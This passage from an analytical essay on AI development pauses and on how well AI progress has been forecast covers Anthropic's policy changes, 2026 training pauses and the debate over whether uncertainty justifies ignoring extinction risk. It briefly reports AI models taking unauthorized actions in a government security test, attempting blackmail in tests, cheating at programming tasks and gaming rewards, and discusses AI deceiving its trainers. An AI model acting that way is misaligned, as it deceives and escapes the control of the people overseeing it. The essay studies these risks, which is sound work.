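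These arguments are reasonable. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They add that the old policy gave the company an incentive to deny that a model was dangerous, since admitting it could force a pause. But they also point out that an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act.

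Anthropic said that the situation it feared, in which it paused and others raced ahead, had not yet arisen. This means it removed the promise before the promise had required it to pause, which is relevant to whether people stop at checkpoints. Anyone who relied on that checkpoint in 2023 would have seen it removed in less than two and a half years.

Anthropic kept two narrower promises. It will delay development if it has a significant lead over everyone else and can't make a strong case that its model is safe. It will also delay if it can't yet make that case but has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can. Both conditions are hard to meet in a close race among companies that keep their work secret. Anthropic revised the policy three more times in the next three months.

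### The pauses of 2026

Later that year, companies did pause some training without an agreement to do so. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which a model took unauthorized actions during a British government security test. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary.

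Axios describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. The summer pauses show that this is too simple, because a company can stop for a few weeks without losing the race. It may even gain by stopping if it would otherwise be training a model that attacks other companies. This reasoning doesn't extend to a pause of several years.

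Some observers doubted that the companies wanted to slow down. In June, Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, provided all the leading laboratories took part and could prove that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*). In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly.

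At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones. Amodei suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

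The AI Futures Project used a computer model of AI progress to estimate how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence:

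| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The first two columns are Lifland's medians, and the last is from Gould and Bostock. Lifland generously assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The six-week delay achieves much less because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. A waiting period slows the research itself, but only partly, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is almost as good.

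These figures come from one model with very uncertain inputs, so the agreement between the two sets of estimates doesn't independently confirm them. But the main result doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Losing six weeks can be a real sacrifice for a company that leads by two or three months, yet barely change when the world gets dangerous AI. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the proposals to slowing from 90 kilometers per hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

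That comparison is fair if the aim is to stop before the edge. It leaves out the possibility that a small voluntary delay makes a larger compulsory one easier to arrange, as Amodei hopes. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

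### What made the difference

The table compares the cases by how much people could gain from continuing, who was able to, and what rules they faced:

| Case | Gain from continuing | Who could continue | Rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Large, and a short wait cost little | Few laboratories at first | Conditions set by the main funder | Work resumed; no known epidemic |
| Human cloning | Small | A few specialists | Bans in many countries | No confirmed births |
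| Embryo editing | Uncertain but growing | Many laboratories | Bans in many countries, prison in China | Three known children; companies preparing |
| Embryo selection | Large | Companies working with fertility clinics | Few in the United States | On sale |
| Mirror bacteria | Small so far | Nobody yet | Mostly voluntary | Too early to tell |
| Connecting AI to the world | Very large | A few rich companies, then their customers | Few | Done |

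Profit is the explanation that best fits the results. Companies took the next step when they could sell what it produced right away and no law prevented it, while nearly everyone refrained when the step offered little money and a high chance of disgrace.

Enforceable law also seems to matter, especially when the forbidden act is hard to hide. Regulators can find out about a gene-edited child and take away the license a fertility doctor needs. Embryo editing and embryo selection both appeal to parents who want healthier or more gifted children. In the United States, Congress has blocked editing, which remains in the laboratory, but not selection, which is on sale. The difference is not purely legal, though, since editing is also much riskier for the child.

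High costs slow people down only if they outweigh the expected profit. Training a leading AI model costs far more than editing an embryo, yet several companies do it every year. Differences in how willing each actor was (*p* in the earlier formula) also mattered more than differences in the number of capable actors (*N*). Many laboratories could edit embryos, but almost none have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo, whereas a handful of AI companies were enough to abandon isolation.

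By these standards, AI development looks like a slope that people will continue down unless the law or the profits change. But six cases are very little evidence for a general rule. Suppose people went down three of six slopes, and we look for a factor present in exactly those three. There are 20 ways to pick three cases out of six, so an irrelevant factor that is present in three cases has a 1 in 20 chance of fitting perfectly. If we try ten independent factors like this after seeing the results, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

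The cases are also not a random sample. People remember Asilomar because so many scientists agreed to stop, and He Jiankui because he didn't. A researcher who quietly drops a dangerous idea leaves no record, and neither does a successful secret program. Later scientists deliberately followed the example of Asilomar, so the biological cases aren't independent. Several of the cases also aren't over. A safer method of cloning, for example, could change what doctors are willing to try.

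A few cases are enough to show that scientists neither always take the next step nor always stop at the checkpoint. People who confidently expected human clones after Dolly were wrong, and so was anyone who expected AI companies to keep their most advanced systems offline. Both groups might have predicted better by asking who would pay for the next step and who could forbid it.

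## How well AI research has been forecast

If nobody could predict what researchers will achieve, forecasts of AI progress would be no more accurate than guesses. People have made such forecasts since the 1950s, and the target dates of enough of them have passed for us to check.

### Old predictions of human-level AI

The best-known study of early AI predictions, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), found that they were generally poor. It used a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave at least a rough date for when machines would match human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. These years were often fifty years apart. The most common prediction was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made, and the 15 predictions whose dates had already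 passed showed much the same pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. This turned out to be a spreadsheet error, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains and both of them accept. The column they had read as "expert" really recorded how a person had arrived at the prediction. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

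| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The people who worked on AGI were the most optimistic. They may have known more, or they may have chosen the field because they were optimistic, and we can't tell which from these numbers.

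The predictions disagree widely even after the correction, so many of them must be badly wrong. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that the spread of answers as a whole could still be informative.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected a poor record because experts tend to judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody predicting human-level AI had had that feedback. They also separated "grind", such as a big engineering project, from "insight", which is having a new idea. People can estimate how long grind will take, but not when an insight will come. One of their examples was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, because mathematicians seldom tried to guess when someone would prove it.

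A famous failure to foresee an insight comes from physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech in The Times. Soon afterward he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, by his own account while crossing a street. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, those two could set off two more atoms, and the energy would multiply. Chemists in Berlin discovered a suitable reaction, the fission of uranium, in December 1938, and four years later a reactor was running in Chicago.

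Rutherford was right that the methods he knew used more energy than they produced, but he hadn't thought of the one that would work. Szilard, however, correctly forecast that a chain reaction could release enormous energy, years before anyone knew which element would sustain it. H. G. Wells made a lucky guess in a novel published in 1914, in which scientists learn to release atomic energy in 1933.

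Forecasts that people wrote down in advance and someone else scored are a fairer test than anecdotes like this, which anyone can find to suit their side.

### Forecasts that have come due

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The table shows how likely the participants had thought the AI results that actually occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

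| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI performs at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. One surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, could explain all four failures, so we shouldn't count them separately.

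The participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about research. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

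Across all 38 questions, individual participants did far better than educated members of the public, but worse than two rules that require no expertise: assume that nothing will change, or that the current trend will continue. The group's median forecasts were much more accurate than a typical individual's. They probably did a little better than the no-change rule, but no better than the trend rule.

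This is embarrassing for the forecasters, but it is little evidence that research is unpredictable, because extending a trend works only if the future resembles the past. However, the simple rules had an easy test, since many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

In a later survey covering a shorter period, 421 people predicted around the end of 2024 where AI would stand a year later. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compares their median answers with the results.

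| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
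| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the starting scores jumped when OpenAI announced a new model, o3, while the survey was open. Even starting from the higher scores, a forecast of no further change would have missed the four test results by an average of 30 percentage points. The median forecasts missed by an average of 10, which is much better than guesswork. They were too high on one test and clearly too low on two.

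Half of these forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected such machines soon were about as accurate as those who didn't.

Forecasters were worse at predicting AI's effects outside the laboratory. They underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern threefold. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, but many forecasters had also assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold in a year, while Epoch AI calculates that it grew about 4.8-fold.

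Test scores are also an imperfect guide to what AI can do at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee, although two led Epoch's ranking of AI capabilities. A forecaster could therefore predict test scores correctly and still be years wrong about when AI will replace researchers.

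### What panels and surveys of experts add

The Forecasting Research Institute now questions the same people repeatedly, which gives them some of the feedback that Armstrong and Sotala found missing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

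The experts had thought this more likely than not, so their forecast wasn't exactly wrong, but they were probably too cautious, as the experts in the 2022 tournament had been. If the chance of success was the same each year, their 60% over 15 years implies about 6% for the first year. The panel also expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies predicted. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) announced the first repeat of a question from the summer of 2025, so researchers can now follow how the panel's opinions change.

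Surveys of AI researchers reach many more people but ask about more distant events. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, one of the largest such studies. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the corresponding date was 2116. A machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job, so a change of wording seems to have moved the date by 69 years. Dates this sensitive to wording are weak evidence about when superintelligence will arrive.

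*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that most people who respond to a survey about AGI have already decided that AGI is worth worrying about. This is a fair objection to such surveys, since only about 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues invited took part. But if enthusiasts dominated every such group, we would expect their forecasts to be too early. On test scores and mathematics, where we can check, experts' forecasts have more often been too late.

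### Steady trends and surprising discoveries

Some parts of research are much easier to forecast than others. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, notes that nobody can predict individual breakthroughs, but that progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular over longer periods. These trends combine many people's work, so one failed idea has little effect on them.

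Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into one scale. From September 2024, the best score rose by about 14 points a year, even though different companies held the lead and used different methods. The best score was 154 at the end of 2025. Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who had come third in the survey of 421 people, predicted on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that it would reach 169 by the end of 2026.

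OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. Then in November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the earlier trend. Cotra had expected the index to rise 15 points, and it rose 20 with weeks left in the year. Her forecast was too low, but it was much more accurate than Popper's argument would suggest.

One of Cotra's predictions about particular abilities was less accurate. She thought AI probably wouldn't be able to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science, but in October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. She was about 80% confident in such predictions, so she expected roughly one in five to be wrong.

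The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the logic puzzle of finding a way to make a long list of conditions true at once. It was proposed in 1999 and holds that every method of solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some fixed number above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new method needs far fewer steps when *n* is very large, because the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*.

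Nobody seems to have forecast this, though some old survey or online discussion could contain a prediction that went unnoticed. Many computer scientists had assumed the opposite, using the hypothesis to argue that many other problems must be hard. Those arguments lost their support within days.

The panel's forecast about a Millennium Prize Problem shows that experts could predict that AI would probably solve some famous problem without knowing which one, or how. This is only partly reassuring for forecasters, because an unexpected discovery can have large consequences even in a year when the overall trend looks normal.

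### A forecast that changed in three months

The AI Futures Project makes unusually specific predictions, so its mistakes are easy to see. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%.

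In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they were "somewhat more confident" because of better methods.

Three months later they changed their minds. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. Its main finding, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), was that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on an internal index since October 2025, up from about 15. METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for around 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would be making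 progress roughly 1.7 times as fast.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say the size of the speedup by November surprised them. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given it less than a 4% chance. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, meaning AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

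Events with a 4% chance do happen, but it is a bad sign when one happens just after the forecasters have become more confident. It should make us doubt the new date too, especially since that date depends heavily on METR's estimate. METR found that Anthropic's progress might be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as before, depending on assumptions about how hard the test questions were, and 1.1 would mean almost no speedup.

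Still, the group has now been wrong in both directions. Critics are right that its dates are unreliable, but they can't infer from this that the real dates are later.

### The record of doomsday predictions

Some critics cite the track record of apocalyptic predictions rather than that of AI forecasts. In his 2017 Scientific American column, Michael Shermer gave the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions" as a reason not to fear an AI apocalypse. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) similarly places AI at the end of a list of predicted disasters that includes nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming.

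Shermer also argued that AI had developed much more slowly than people predicted, which would leave time for safety checks. That was reasonable in 2017, but progress has since outpaced the forecasts of the 2022 tournament. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017) replied to a related article by Shermer that AI, unlike cars and most other technologies, may build better versions of itself. That is a reason to doubt that progress will stay gradual, but it doesn't answer the argument about failed prophecies.

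That argument estimates the chance of a new event from how often similar events have happened. The estimate can depend heavily on which group of similar events, or reference class, one picks. Predictions that the world will end have never come true, but specialists' warnings about particular disasters sometimes have. Engineers and journalists warned for years that a hurricane could flood New Orleans before one did in 2005, and epidemiologists had long expected a pandemic before COVID-19. Shermer would have to use the details of the AI-risk argument to justify grouping it with the prophecies rather than the warnings.

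If a prediction of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be here to count it. The record would therefore show no successful predictions of extinction, however dangerous the world had been. Similarly, living skydivers will all say they have never had a fatal accident, so we can't learn from their answers how safe skydiving is.

Humanity's survival may still be some evidence that past risks were low. Suppose people have lived through ten dangerous periods. If each carried a 20% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving all ten was 11%. If each carried a 0.1% risk, it was 99%, or about nine times as high. Some philosophers think we can use this difference to infer that the risks were low, just as a prisoner who survives a firing squad may suspect that the soldiers meant to miss. Others reply that we could only ever have observed survival, whatever the risks were. The dispute is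 unresolved, but on either view the number of failed prophecies is weaker evidence than it looks.

Even if every past prophecy has failed, the next one could still come true. Under a simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of success after *n* failures and no successes is 1/(*n* + 2), or about 1% after a hundred failed prophecies. This figure is only illustrative, because the rule treats all the cases as alike and they aren't. Many warnings also claim only a small risk. If twenty people each correctly warn that a different, independent disaster has a 5% chance of happening, there is still a 36% chance that none of them happens.

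Some predicted harms never happen because people act on the warning. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the worst damage never came, so it would be odd to count the chemists' warning as a failed forecast.

Shermer's argument is stronger for disasters that would have left plenty of survivors to record them, such as worldwide famine or the collapse of industrial society. People have predicted these many times, often with great confidence, and they haven't happened. If ten such predictions had each deserved 90% confidence and were independent, the chance of all ten failing would have been one in ten billion. Even allowing for the few disasters that people prevented, those who confidently predict collapse tend to be far too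 confident. This is a good reason to be skeptical of MIRI's figure of more than 90%, and to ask anyone who predicts catastrophe for evidence about AI itself. It is a much weaker objection to an estimate of 5%.

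## Whether unpredictability is a reason to set the risk aside

Some forecasters have predicted AI test scores fairly well, but nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. So suppose the critics are right that nobody can say how likely an AI catastrophe is. The last step in dismissing the risk is to infer that nobody then has a reason to act.

People guard against some unpredictable dangers and ignore others. Someone who can't tell whether the ice on a lake will hold usually walks around it, but hardly anyone prepares for an alien invasion, even though nobody can rule one out. Something besides unpredictability must explain the difference.

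### Cowen and Alexander

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen makes the best-known argument for going ahead despite the uncertainty. He points out that nobody who saw the first printing presses had any idea what they would bring. Printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, and it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen expects AI to change the world just as much, and he thinks nobody can foresee the results beyond the short term. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely.

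Cowen also suggests why intelligent people talk themselves into alarm. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so it is easier to describe how everything could end than how a complicated society would adapt. People therefore become gloomier the longer they reason about the future from scratch. This bias is plausible, but he doesn't say how large it is, and people can be biased toward a belief that is true.

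Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He calls the move from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine" the "safe uncertainty fallacy". To show what is wrong with it, he imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Having no idea what to expect from it would not reassure anyone.

Alexander considers three ways to repair the argument:

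- Things that could kill everyone almost never do, so the risk is low unless someone shows otherwise. But one can choose other comparisons. No major invention has wiped out humanity, but, on Alexander's telling, each more intelligent human species wiped out the one before it.
- Extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible futures, so its chance is about 1%. But anyone can lengthen such a list. The aliens might want to study us, buy uranium from us or convert us to their religion, and adding more stories doesn't make the ship any safer.
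- Nobody has proved that AI will kill everyone, so we should assume it won't. Alexander compares this to early 2020, when some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. Nobody had yet studied whether it did.

These replies are convincing, but Alexander then makes a similar mistake. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Someone totally uncertain about whether AI will kill everyone, make everyone rich, or do neither would then have to give each outcome 50%, which adds up to 150%. Total ignorance supports neither a low number nor a high one. Alexander's own estimate of extinction risk was 33%, and he doesn't claim to get it from ignorance alone.

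Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), calling Alexander's account a "gross misrepresentation". He has some grounds for complaint, since in his essay he supports work on making AI safe and mentions that he has funded some. He also appeals to Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability.

Cowen's best answer is that people can't choose to keep things as they are. Some ask whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He replies that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. He says that consumers, businesses and armies want AI, that China will build it if America doesn't, and that no agency is going to ban it. He adds that people can't make AI much safer until they have seen more of it.

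This is a much better argument than the one Alexander attacked, but it no longer depends on unpredictability. It relies on forecasts that China would carry on, that international agreement is out of reach, and that the good "will considerably outweigh the bad." These are medium-term forecasts, the kind Cowen says nobody is good at making. His prediction about politics has been fairly accurate so far. The White House accord of September 2026 shows that Washington is more concerned than it was in 2023, but it sets no limit on speed.

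Cowen may also be asking for more foresight than a warning needs. *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* points out that engineers can say a reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society over the next century. The comparison is limited, because engineers understand reactors much better than anyone understands advanced AI.

### Whether the probabilities mean anything

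Cowen declines to give a probability, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore the probabilities other people give. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic.

Inductive estimates use past cases, as when an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction from AI by comparing it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but these comparisons don't show how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

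Deductive estimates use a reliable model. For example, astronomers can work out how often large asteroid impacts should happen from the thousands of small ones they have seen, and they can estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them said 1% or less. The participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

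Narayanan and Kapoor think we couldn't trust even the forecasters with the best records on AI risk. They argue that we wouldn't believe someone who is good at predicting elections if she announced that aliens would land next year. They add that ordinary scores barely show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They calculate that, under one common scoring rule, it would take about a trillion forecasts to reliably distinguish a perfect forecaster from one who never gives a probability below 1%.

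That figure is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, few of which are about rare events. A better test would ask only about rare events. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, either she exaggerated or she was unlucky, because if her estimates were right, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So we can catch people who exaggerate rare risks in general. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that being good at estimating other rare risks might not make someone good at estimating this one.

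*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) does not object to companies using forecasts of AI risk, but it argues that a state must justify restricting people's freedom and that a guess is not enough. It recommends that governments try to reduce the uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected trouble. Against AI-written scam emails, for instance, it recommends better filters over restrictions on the models. It also warns that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things worse, for example by leaving AI in the hands of a few companies.

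Aryeh Englander, a reader of their blog (then called AI Snake Oil), asked whether uncertainty also counts against their view. If nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase the risk. They could answer that they only need to show that the case for restrictions is too weak, but they would then have to argue that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions.

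Narayanan and Kapoor classify catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They don't put nuclear war in this class. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote AI 2027, argues that nobody has an objective probability for nuclear war either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. No one has a precise model of how AI will affect trust between people either, though Narayanan and Kapoor treat the erosion of trust as a real concern.

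The estimates do differ in degree, since the top of the Metaculus range is 2.5 times the bottom, while the top of the AI experts' range is 48 times the bottom. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI is the harder case. But dismissing the risk requires a reason to act as if it were zero, and the fact that an estimate is very unreliable is only a reason to give it less weight.

The AI Futures Project's main example of what can go wrong is COVID-19. On March 3, 2020, Cowen himself described two groups. The "growthers" saw cases multiplying in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. The "base-raters" thought that the world rarely changes quickly and that very bad outcomes were unlikely, even if they couldn't say why. Cowen wasn't sure who was right, though he was becoming more worried. One example proves little, and the AI Futures Project also mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which came to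 nothing, but COVID-19 shows that a danger can be both speculative and real.

### Whether anything could refute the warning

Marc Andreessen asked what observation would refute the warnings about AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) developed this question into a detailed case against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer.

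Critics who raise this objection say that a theory about how training shapes an AI's goals should predict something about existing AI systems. If it makes predictions only about a future superintelligence, nobody can test it until it is too late. These critics don't demand to see a hostile superintelligence before they believe in one.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behavior from a chatbot tells us little about its goals, because its developers trained it until it behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could doubt anyone's friendly behavior like this. A coworker who brings homemade cookies might be generous or planning to poison the office, but nobody should take the poisoning seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

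The comparison is unfair in one respect. We know a lot about coworkers, who have much the same brains as we do, and nobody selected them from millions of variants for seeming nice. But Barnett and colleagues have found a real problem. Yudkowsky and Soares cite bad behavior as support for their theory, including models that attempted blackmail in tests or cheated at programming tasks, so they also have to count good behavior as evidence against it.

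The strength of evidence depends on what each theory predicts. Suppose that a model with dangerous goals would misbehave in 30% of tests and a safe one in 10%, and that we initially think the two are equally likely. If the model misbehaves in one test, the probability that it is dangerous rises from 50% to 75%. If it behaves well, the probability falls to 44%. One good result is weak evidence of safety, but many independent ones would add up. They would count for much less if the model could tell that it was being tested, because then even a dangerous model might behave well every time.

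*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to the essay, accepts much of the criticism. Its author complains that pessimists can always answer good results by saying that the models are hiding something or that superintelligence will work differently. Tools that showed a model's real goals might settle the first point, but not the second.

One participant in the online discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay defended the warning, arguing that some dangers can't appear in weak systems. For example, an AI can't follow a strategy for deceiving its trainers until it is capable enough to work one out. If a person can think of such a strategy, a superintelligence presumably could too. This is a good reason to think deception is possible, but it isn't evidence of how likely an AI would be to try it.

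Another participant argued that Yudkowsky deserved no credit for predicting that AI systems would cheat on their objectives, because researchers had seen this long before. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist earned rewards for riding toward a goal and lost nothing for riding away from it, so it rode in circles. Such earlier examples mean Yudkowsky deserves less credit, but they support part of the warning, because they show that AI systems have for decades pursued what their developers rewarded instead of what the developers wanted.

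Barnett and colleagues accept that this kind of cheating is a plausible risk, but they object to the leap from there to near-certain extinction. The charge of untestability is strong against that leap, since someone who claims over 90% confidence ought to be able to say what would lower it. The charge is much weaker against someone who thinks the risk is 5%. It also applies to the opposite claim, that developers will keep a superintelligence safe by fixing problems as they arise, because nobody can test that on a superintelligence either. A claim that is hard to test may still be true, and if it is about a disaster, people have to decide what to do before they find out.

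### How likely a risk has to be

To decide whether a precaution is worth taking, we need to compare its cost with the harm it can be expected to prevent. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe without the precaution, L the loss if it happens, C the cost of the precaution, and *r* the share of the risk that the precaution removes. The expected loss is *p*L without the precaution and *p*(1 − *r*)L with it, so the precaution saves *pr*L on average. It pays if this is more than C, which means:

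*p* > C/(*r*L)

If the loss would be 1,000 times as large as the burden of the precaution, and the precaution removes a tenth of the risk, it is worth taking when *p* is above 1/(0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. The experts in the tournament disagree about whether the risk is above 1%.

It does not follow that they disagree about every precaution. The table compares this one with a cheaper and a more drastic one, using invented costs and the experts' low, median and high estimates. The last three columns show the expected gain after subtracting the cost:

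| Precaution | C | *r* | Threshold | *p* = 0.25% | *p* = 3% | *p* = 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.1 | 5% | 0.2% | +0.025 | +1.4 | +5.9 |
| Moderate | 1 | 10% | 1% | −0.75 | +2 | +11 |
| Drastic | 20 | 50% | 4% | −18.75 | −5 | +40 |

The cheap precaution is worth taking at all three estimates of *p*, so people can agree on it without settling their dispute. For the other two precautions, some estimates fall above the threshold and some below, so we can't use the formula to decide until we say more about *p*.

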